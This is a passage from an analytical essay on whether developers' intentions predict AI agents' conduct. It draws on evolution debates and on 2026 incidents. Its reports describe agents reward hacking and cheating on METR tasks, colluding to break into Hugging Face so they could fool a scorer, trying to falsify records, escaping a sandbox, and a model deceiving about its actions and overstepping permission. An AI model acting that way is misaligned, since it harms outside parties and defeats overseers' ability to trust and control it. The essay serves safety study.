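If each premise had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. The forecast could still come true even if a premise failed, because an agent can behave as its designers intended, but for a different reason than they intended. For example, an assistant that only wants high ratings will be helpful as long as its users rate helpful answers highly.

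### How each premise can fail

Designers often haven't decided exactly what they want. They want an agent to find clever shortcuts but not to cheat. OpenAI concedes in a technical report that shortcuts are often the desired behaviour, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a slow program, and the agent stores the answers it expects to need and looks them up. This is good engineering in some programs but defeats the purpose in others. If the designers never considered whether they wanted this, we can't use their intention to predict what the agent will do, however good their method is.

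Designers with a definite goal can still fail to give it to the agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it for points, which it could earn by hitting targets along the course. It learned to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished. This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure in a way the designers did not want.

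An agent may also start out with the right goal and then drop it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a security test considered running code on another company's servers, reasoned that its instructions didn't cover this, and stopped. Another agent then sent it the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline, and it carried on as if someone in charge had given permission. Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to protect their final goals may not apply here, because he was describing an agent with a definite final goal. This one may have had only a set of instructions and a vague idea of who was allowed to change them.

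The last premise can fail even when an agent pursues the outcome its designers asked for. OpenAI told an agent in training to publish a post on a practice social media site and to make the post's "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The site had no setting for this, so the agent searched the computer it was using, found a way to take full control of it, and changed the time. Nothing suggests it had another goal. As in the chess examples, an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its actions.

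### Surprises from earlier systems

Researchers were collecting such cases long before language models became capable agents. In digital evolution, computer programs or simulated creatures reproduce with random changes, and a researcher sets the criterion that determines which ones reproduce most. Natural selection works similarly, but without a designer who intends a particular result. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered dozens of anecdotes from this field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one of them, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would evolve to walk or crawl. Some evolved tall bodies and fell over, which briefly made them fast.

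The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna began a public catalogue of specification gaming in the same year, and it soon contained dozens of examples. Collections like these show that the problem occurs with many methods and many kinds of task. They don't show how often it occurs, because people submit surprising results and leave out experiments that went as planned.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin, to demonstrate a different problem. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its ability in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

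CoinRun's designers correctly rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. But as long as the coin was at the far right, an agent trying to reach the coin and one trying to go right would earn the same rewards. Anyone who watched the boat during its training could see that it wasn't racing, but someone who watched the CoinRun agent complete a thousand training levels would have seen no sign that it wasn't trying to reach the coin.

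The CoinRun failure was also easy to correct, but only once someone had thought of moving the coin. When the researchers moved it in even a small share of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

### A score that depends on how testers count cheating

Specification gaming now makes it hard to measure what the most capable models can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR does this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself might finish such a task in ten minutes. The horizon does not measure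 how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

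METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The scoring rule can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50 per cent. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, failing two and cheating on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent if the testers ignore the attempts that involved cheating. The tasks would therefore appear to be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

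METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The figure of over 270 hours counts finding a hidden answer as doing the work, and it is far beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

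METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its best rivals in software and research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

The people who wrote METR's tasks intended models to solve them within the rules. Someone who knew only this intention would have predicted honest attempts, some successful and some not. METR adds that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can affect how often a model cheats, so we cannot expect the rates it found to hold everywhere.

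### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where AI developers share models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, although no person had told them to.

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how much the models could do. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

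Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of them got onto the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents obtained limited private data there and later broke into part of OpenAI's research network. The company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

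Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into their targets. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

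OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes how the supposed check kept agents going. The independent account explains the attack better, because many agents continued it long after they had the answers. Someone who knew that the agents wanted a high score, but not what they believed about the scorer, would have expected them to submit their flags and stop. To predict an agent's actions, we therefore need to know what it believes as well as what it wants.

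The evidence about motive comes mainly from the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say the report discloses any removal that matters to their conclusions. Many agents wanted to falsify the records of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their written reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't look at it. This makes the written reasoning more credible.

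One of the investigators also discussed the attack in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on a copy of the post offered a simpler explanation, that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This fits the argument for instrumental convergence. Some agents collected passwords and access without a specific use in mind, because these might be useful later.

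But it doesn't explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. The experiments helped only the other agents, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they extended this habit to situations where they didn't have the tool. If so, the failure resembles the one in CoinRun. The designers wanted agents to cooperate on work assigned to them jointly, and the agents learned to cooperate more widely.

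Training had also rewarded cheating. OpenAI had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Like the models that became broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code, the research model had apparently learned something in training that affected its behaviour elsewhere.

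The agents understood what OpenAI wanted. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but they still took part. The essay on If Anyone Builds It predicts this kind of failure, in which a capable AI knows exactly what its operators meant but does not care. That description doesn't fit all of the agents. One decided that the attack was "clearly unethical" and refused to join, and others objected to particular tactics, such as emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access. OpenAI's intentions were the same for the agents that joined and those that refused, so they can't explain the difference.

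### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. OpenAI's tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

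According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra also exceeded its authority by sometimes carrying on without asking the user's permission, or using outside tools when this could be unsafe. One improvement was that it was less likely to stop before completing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

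OpenAI doesn't yet know why the model got worse at staying within its limits, and plans to investigate. Part of the difficulty may be that the designers' goal is too vague. OpenAI wants an agent that asks permission often enough to be safe, but not so often that it is barely useful. It is hard to say exactly where that balance lies, and harder to reward an agent for getting it right in thousands of different tasks.

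Other OpenAI models have caused trouble since the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent in training that should have been offline got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. OpenAI says the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. It has also disclosed that its systems interacted inappropriately with American and Australian government websites.

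METR has documented 44 cases of agents built by leading AI companies defying their users' wishes, escaping from a test environment or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To estimate how likely an agent is to misbehave on a given task, we would also need to know how many tasks agents completed as their users intended.

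### When intentions do predict conduct

A developer who says that its assistant will answer questions, refuse some dangerous requests and write computer code when asked will usually be right, and most users rely on that forecast every day. Incident reports leave out the agents that do their task and stop. Even in the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 of them joined the exchange of messages. This is weaker evidence of obedience than it seems, because some of the others may never have found the exchange.

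Designers can also correct failures once they know about them. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it observed in training. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task when working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's coding product could cut this rate by more than 99%. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm, so stating an intention clearly can make an agent much more likely to respect it.

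OpenAI reports a similar improvement between models. It built a test based on the incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task that may lead it to go beyond what it is allowed to do. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did so in none. OpenAI also says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

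These are a company's results for its own product, and an outside test of the same two models suggests the opposite. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models simulated cybersecurity tasks and recorded how often they carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will use. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which the institute tested less. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra attacked even after the institute had explicitly told it that anything not on a list was off limits.

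Some of this increase may reflect skill rather than willingness, because the institute's percentages count only completed attacks, and a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail. The institute also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the public version should be safer than these figures suggest. Even so, GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor on one test of staying within limits and more than four times worse on another.

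OpenAI's test closely resembled a failure the company had already studied, and the institute's test didn't. We would expect this if designers are good at correcting known failures but can't rely on a correction to carry over to other situations. When a developer says it has fixed a problem, we can reasonably predict better behaviour in situations like those that revealed it, but we should be less confident about tasks that give the agent a new way to overstep its limits.

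### Testing instead of inferring

A developer who tests an agent doesn't have to rely on any of the four premises. It can predict that the agent will behave as it did in the tests when situations are similar, without knowing what the agent wants or whether anyone intended the behaviour. OpenAI now requires its most advanced models to pass an alignment evaluation before even its own staff may use them. OpenAI's intentions for GPT-6.1 Astra were presumably no worse than for its predecessors, but tests of the model gave the company a reason to change its forecast, and it cancelled the release.

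Passing a test is only limited evidence that a model will behave well, even in familiar situations. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of misbehaving each time it does a certain kind of task. It has about a 74 per cent chance of passing all of 300 independent trials (0.999^300). If a company runs 10,000 copies and each does the task once, it should expect about ten to misbehave. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

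Ten failures out of 10,000 may be tolerable if they are independent, but agents that can communicate may not fail independently. One agent set up the main channel that the others used before the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the channel for several hours joined in. Testing the agents one at a time would not have shown how each behaved when hundreds of others were asking for its help.

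A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Lehman and colleagues describe an early example involving programs much simpler than any language model. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to respond to features of the test environment by not reproducing there, and then reproduced quickly once they were back among the others. They did this without any awareness of being tested, because Ofria's test favoured programs that behaved differently during it.

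Language models can go further and reason about tests in words. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation and showed substantial awareness of its situation. Such awareness can distort results in either direction. A model that knows a cyberattack is simulated might carry it out because nobody will be hurt. The AI Security Institute warns that this kind of awareness may have affected some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. A model might also behave well because it expects consequences, then behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking.

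METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer signs of misconduct, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR has some evidence for this concern, because OpenAI reported an incident in which a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

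The argument is reasonable, but it makes test results hard to interpret. A clean result could mean that the developers have fixed the problem or that the model has learned to hide it, and we can't tell which from the test alone. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out. Without that access, a model's good behaviour in a test is stronger evidence when the model couldn't have detected the test, and when misconduct would have been difficult to hide.

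Even a model that never recognises that it is being tested can surprise its developers in a situation that no test covered. OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their tasks. The more effort an agent could spend on its task, the more likely it was to join the others. A test that gave a single agent a solvable task and stopped it after an hour would probably have shown nothing alarming. OpenAI has since built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, but accepts that future incidents may look different.

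Developers can deal with part of this problem without predicting what an agent will do, if they watch it work and recognise misconduct early enough to stop it. OpenAI had an automated system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running during the July evaluation. When the company later ran the current version of the system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

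On 20 September, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI 15 minutes after the agent in training reached the public chatbot, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. This kind of monitoring also works only while models write down their real plans. METR praises OpenAI for not penalising models in training for what they write in their reasoning, since a model that lost reward for admitting that it planned to cheat might learn to cheat without admitting it.

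## Human evolution as a precedent for trained agents

Developers can test and monitor the agents they have built, but nobody can yet test an agent far more intelligent than any person. Some people therefore look to human evolution as a precedent, because it is the only case we know of in which a process that favoured one thing produced a highly intelligent agent.

Humans can serve as evidence about other agents in two ways. One is to predict an agent's behaviour directly from human behaviour, for example by expecting an AI to crave status because people do. This is open to the objection that evolved minds are no template for all minds. The other is to ask how people came to crave status, and whether training could give an AI goals in a similar way. This approach doesn't assume that the AI will share any human desire, but anyone using it has to show that training resembles natural selection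 in the relevant ways.

### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the second kind of argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favours genes whose carriers pass on more copies of them, either by having children or by helping relatives who carry the same genes. Biologists call success at this inclusive fitness, and hardly anyone tries to maximise it. Lawfare's review of the book notes that people crave ice cream and Doritos even though evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce. People also use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI may end up wanting something other than what it was trained for.

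*Thou Art Godshatter*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, explains how humans came to want things other than fitness. Animals evolved to find particular things rewarding, such as eating, building nests and having sex. An apple tastes good, so an animal's brain only has to work out how to get more apples off the tree. When our ancestors became able to make elaborate plans, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. This was a much simpler change than rebuilding the brain to pursue fitness, and it didn't require anyone to have the idea of fitness.

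For most of history, sweet food contained energy and sex often led to children, so people who pursued these rewards also tended to leave descendants. Later, people found ways to get the rewards without the energy or children. The artificial sweetener sucralose, for example, provides almost no energy.

One objection is that many people still want children. *A lot of people want kids*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, answers that they want families rather than copies of their genes. Sperm banks have to pay donors, but a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would presumably pay the sperm bank. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. The site also describes a hypothetical treatment that would replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, making the child immune to every illness while leaving the child's personality unchanged.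 Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually accept it, even though it would end the line of genes that natural selection had favoured.

They fear that an AI might care about kindness in the way that people care about genetic fitness. If developers reward an AI when users say they feel better, it might come to value hearing those words. Once it was powerful enough, it might prefer a machine that repeated them forever to any living user, much as people choose sucralose for a sweet taste without the calories.

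### What observers could have predicted

The book imagines two observers, Klurl and Trapaucius, who watch apes on the savannah and try to predict what the apes' descendants will want. If they knew all about the selection pressures, they could predict a taste for fatty, sweet and salty food, because energy is scarce and bodies need salt. Yudkowsky suggests that they might then guess bear fat with honey and flakes of salt, which fits the description at least as well as ice cream does. Sucralose would be even harder to predict, because people buy it to avoid the energy that led a taste for sweetness to evolve.

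Bear fat is a better guess than it sounds, since people who have tried the dish report enjoying it. The observers would be wrong mainly about what supermarkets sell, which depends partly on cows being much easier to farm than bears. To predict what an agent will make, we need to know about its surroundings as well as its tastes.

In the discussion of Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of the book, Falk Lieder argues that sucralose and contraception were predictable. Any agent with limited resources needs a way to detect when it has achieved a useful subgoal, such as finding energy. The detector can check only a few features, and it will be most accurate about distinctions that mattered during the agent's development. Our ancestors never needed to distinguish sugar from sucralose, so we should expect a good imitation of sugar to taste sweet to us. Lieder thinks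 developers could use the same reasoning to predict how an AI will go wrong.

Erich Grunewald replied that this works for simple cases, but that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism from selection pressures. He allows that Lieder's method might show that failures are likely, though not which ones. A developer who knows that failures are likely can still ask what else would trigger a given reward. Someone who asked this about the boat-racing game might have noticed that the boat could score points without finishing the race. The method is less useful for an agent that can invent new things, because developers can't check their rewards against inventions nobody has thought of.

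The observers would also have had to predict human culture. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the example of the end of legal slavery across most of the world. Christians who believed that God had created all people with equal status played a large part in it. That belief may have spread because it gave Christians a reason to send missionaries abroad. To forecast what people today think about slavery, Klurl and Trapaucius would have needed to foresee which ideas would spread and in what order.

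Some broad forecasts about human behaviour would have required much less information. Somebody who studied people 100,000 years ago would have found that they loved their children, took revenge and felt sympathy for one another, and could have correctly predicted that these tendencies would last. That prediction would have come from studying the people themselves, not from knowing that natural selection favours fitness. Developers can likewise study the model they have trained instead of reasoning only from the measure they trained it on.

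### Whether selection had a target

Human evolution is not an example of a designer failing to get what they wanted, because natural selection has no intentions. Nobody had intended early humans to have as many children as possible, so the later invention of the condom did not defeat anyone's plan.

Fitness may not even have been a target in a looser sense, because it only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Suppose 10 per cent of a population carries a certain gene, and carriers leave 10 per cent more descendants than everyone else. In the next generation, the gene's share will be

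(0.10 × 1.1) / (0.10 × 1.1 + 0.90),

or about 10.9 per cent. The calculation is the same whether the gene thickens fur or makes parents more patient. What selection actually favours is a particular trait in particular surroundings, such as thick fur in a cold climate, and it may favour thin fur if the climate warms. On this view, humans did not miss a target called fitness. They have hunger, lust and parental love because selection favoured those traits, and the traits have survived enormous changes in how people live.

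This is a good objection to describing humans as a failed attempt to build a fitness maximiser. But an observer who knows only that a process favours high fitness still can't tell which desires will result. Training raises a similar difficulty, because it strengthens whatever produced a high score, and an agent may come to want any of several things that went along with high scores. Unlike evolution, developers have intentions, so it can matter to them if the agent wants something other than what they intended.

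*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also objects that humans are, by any reasonable measure, somewhat aligned with natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people may care about passing on some of their traits, and the essay replies that this is what spreading one's genes means. On this view, parents who accepted the DNA treatment would still be reproducing, as long as their children could pass on the family's traits in some other way.

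Many people care a little about evolutionary success if it means having descendants who resemble them, but almost nobody does if it means copying particular molecules. People who could afford children and choose to have none aren't pursuing it in either sense. So human evolution is better evidence that a process can produce goals only partly related to what it favoured than that it produces unrelated goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a partial relation could still be disastrous, since an AI that cared slightly about people might keep a few of them on a small preserve and use everything else for itself.

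### Pope's case against the comparison

In 2022, Soares warned that an AI's abilities might grow suddenly and spread to many new areas, while the methods that had kept its goals acceptable stopped working. He called this a "sharp left turn" and used human evolution as a precedent. Human abilities have grown enormously in a period so short that natural selection has hardly changed the brain.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities grew rapidly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Natural selection acts on genes, which affect how a brain learns. Each animal then learns for itself throughout its life. In most species, nearly everything it has learned disappears when it dies, and only the slight change in the population's genes remains.

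Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what they learn survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The figures are guesses, but the argument depends only on the uncontroversial premise that people learn much faster than genes change.

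Nobody trains AI by this wasteful method. To reproduce it, developers would have to create a vast number of learners, let each one learn for billions of steps without supervision, make a small change to the design, and then delete them all. Instead, they put most of their computing power into adjusting one large model directly. Pope concludes that AI training does not waste a comparable amount of learning that a sudden change could put to use.

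He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other companies needn't worry that their cars will explode for the same reason, and would learn nothing useful from the wreckage.

Pope also denies that modern tastes show what happens when a trained agent enters a new environment. The CoinRun agent is an example of that, because it ran past the coin after researchers moved it. Modern people, however, did not learn on the savannah and then move to a world with supermarkets. They grow up with supermarkets, and their brains learn from them. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern humans as different training runs of similar systems, so we should expect their desires to differ.

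His separate answer about ice cream, according to a summary in the discussion of his *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, is that natural selection had no chance to act against a taste for it, because there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment. Developers, by contrast, can penalise an AI for doing things they don't want. OpenAI's corrections of known reward hacks show that this is a real advantage, but it covers only behaviour that developers can notice and provoke in training. They can't penalise an AI for misusing an invention that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to correct it later, while they still could.

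### How well the objection holds up

Pope's explanation works better against the claim about speed than against the claim about goals. It gives a specific cause for the growth in human abilities and a good reason to think that AI training lacks that cause. He accepts that AI progress could become very fast for other reasons, for instance if AIs did most of the research on improving AI, or if they gathered their own training data. He considers the second riskier, because a model that repeatedly chose what to learn from might drift away from values people could accept.

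On goals, Pope shows that human evolution differs from ordinary training, but this doesn't settle which differences matter. We can compare genes to the program that developers write, including its learning rule and rewards, and a person's life to a training run. This comparison looks less hopeful than Pope suggests, because human genes supply some crude rewards, such as sweetness, and each person forms goals that nobody could infer from those rewards. Developers also choose rewards and find out afterwards what the model has learned.

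Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, defends the older comparison between training and evolution. Gradient descent is the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Buckman points out that developers train a network in one phase and use it in another, while people's lives have no such division. Networks also train on text from the whole internet, far more than anyone could read. These are important differences from human learning, but they don't make training the same as evolution. Evolution has no separate period of use either, since selection continues as long as people have children.

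Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ, and think the difference makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they describe both as processes that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce some required behaviour. But the instructions produced by natural selection have to fit into a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases, which holds about 750 megabytes at two bits per base. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, or about 135 for every base in the genome.

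They argue that the limited space in the genome helped to make humans honest. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but their genes could not hold a complete guide to when lying would be safe, so the simplest way to make them look like good friends was often to make them good friends. A neural network, however, has room for a vast number of separate conversational habits, so it can appear friendly in every situation its developers test without being friendly.

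This is a plausible explanation of why the same reward might produce different motives, but it doesn't establish what networks learn. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions. The models that learned to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated conversations, so they had apparently learned something broader than a list of separate habits. The broader lesson was a bad one, but it is evidence that a network able to learn separate habits won't necessarily learn only those.

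*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A dog breeder has a purpose, looks at each litter, and doesn't breed the dogs that bite. As a result, most dogs are friendly to people, which nobody could have predicted from the fitness of wolves. A commenter on Hanson's review quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry as saying that house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates.

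Breeding is the better comparison for the period when developers control training and can respond to what they see. But breeders can select only for traits they notice, and their choices sometimes have side effects. People bred pugs for flat faces, and many pugs struggle to breathe as a result. The comparison also leaves out deception. METR worries that a future model might hide bad behaviour until it is out of its developers' control, which dog breeders don't have to worry about.

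### How people acquire values within a lifetime

Pope thinks the way a person learns during a lifetime tells us more about AI than evolution does, although he calls being more informative than evolution a "stupidly low bar". People who take this approach ask what happens in a growing child's brain that makes the child care about some things for their own sake, rather than what selection favoured.

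Genes cannot specify who a child's sister is. Newborns respond to simple rewards such as warmth, food and comfort, but most children come to love particular people and would not give them up for more food. The fact that selection favoured families may explain why brains learn in this way, but not how. If researchers knew the mechanism, they might be able to build something similar into an AI. Engineers used the aerodynamics of birds' wings, without repeating the evolution that produced them, to build aircraft that can carry loads no bird could lift.

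This approach uses humans as evidence about how values can form, without assuming that an AI will share specific human attachments such as love for a sister. Some intelligent agents value much weaker beings for their own sake, as parents value babies and as some people value animals enough to stop eating them. So at least one process can produce such values in an intelligent agent, even if it often fails.

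Critics answer that the process may depend on features of the human brain that an AI lacks. *Human Values Are Contingent* gives a possible explanation of empathy. Our ancestors needed to predict the people around them, and because their brains were much alike, they could do this by using their own brains to simulate being the other person. But the simulation wasn't fully separate from their own feelings, so people tend to wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe.

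A neural network doesn't begin with a human-like brain that it can use in this way. It has no toes or pain signals, so it must learn about human pain from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a person can predict what a drunk will say without getting drunk, and they think a model can likewise predict what a kind person will say without becoming kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even intelligent aliens would necessarily develop kindness. Aliens that were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved to calculate how closely they were related to each individual, and to help a relative that shared 50 per cent of their genes more than one that shared 12.5 per cent. Such aliens might form alliances without ever feeling kindness towards a stranger. Yudkowsky and Soares still think kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI that learned by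 predicting text and solving artificial problems.

The shortcut they describe may have a partial counterpart in language models. Marks and colleagues found that a model uses many of the same internal representations for its assistant as for characters in stories. Humans model others by adapting a model of themselves. Developers seem to do the reverse, making an assistant by adapting a network's models of others. The assistant might therefore show some concern for other people. The finding doesn't show that this concern would survive further training, or that anything in the network resembles a person's wince at someone else's pain.

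The critics' answer is strong against anyone who expects an AI to become kind simply because it is intelligent or because people raise it like a child. It is weaker against researchers who aim to find the mechanism and reproduce it, since engineers might then be able to add the missing equipment. Nobody yet knows whether they could. Yudkowsky and Soares present their account of empathy as a guess, and their opponents have no complete account either.

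### The charge of inconsistency

If Anyone Builds It rejects arguments that treat AIs as human, including those that support its conclusion. The site also advises against generic biological analogies, because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case on human evolution, which may seem inconsistent.

Someone can reject humans as a template for AIs and still cite them as a counterexample. A single exception, however unusual, refutes the claim that an agent always wants whatever the process that made it favoured, and humans are such an exception. This argument doesn't require AIs to resemble humans in any way.

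The two positions conflict when people use evolution to predict what will probably happen. According to a passage Hanson quotes from the book, a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. Human evolution can support such a strong forecast only if training closely resembles natural selection. But when an optimist points out that evolution also made many people kind, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training is too different for kindness to carry over. If that difference weakens the optimist's inference, it should also weaken, to some extent, the inference from human evolution to misaligned AI.

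They could answer that the two forecasts aren't equally demanding, because kindness is one particular result that may need particular causes, while an AI can differ from its developers' intentions in countless ways. This makes their position consistent, but it turns their forecast into an antiprediction. Most of its support then comes from the claim that acceptable goals are rare among those training might produce, and human evolution only illustrates it. That claim is open to the same questions as other counting arguments.

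Hanson objects that the same argument would apply to our descendants. Selection and experience will change them too, and we can't predict exactly what they will want. If unpredictable change is enough to make powerful AIs kill everyone, he says, we should also expect our descendants to kill everyone weaker than themselves. He sees less difference between humans and AIs than his critics do, because culture can change human desires a great deal.

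Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that future humans will probably have brains much like ours, which gives us a specific reason to expect them to share many of our desires, and that an AI has no such brain. This answers much of Hanson's objection, but their own account of slavery weakens the reply. If kindness to strangers depended on a chain of religious accidents, our descendants could lose it while keeping the same brains. Hanson also points out that people may have a long time to reward or correct an AI's behaviour. The analogy with evolution can't tell us whether they will, because natural selection involved no one who could notice an unwanted trait, such as a taste for sucralose, and try to correct it.

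### What one case can support

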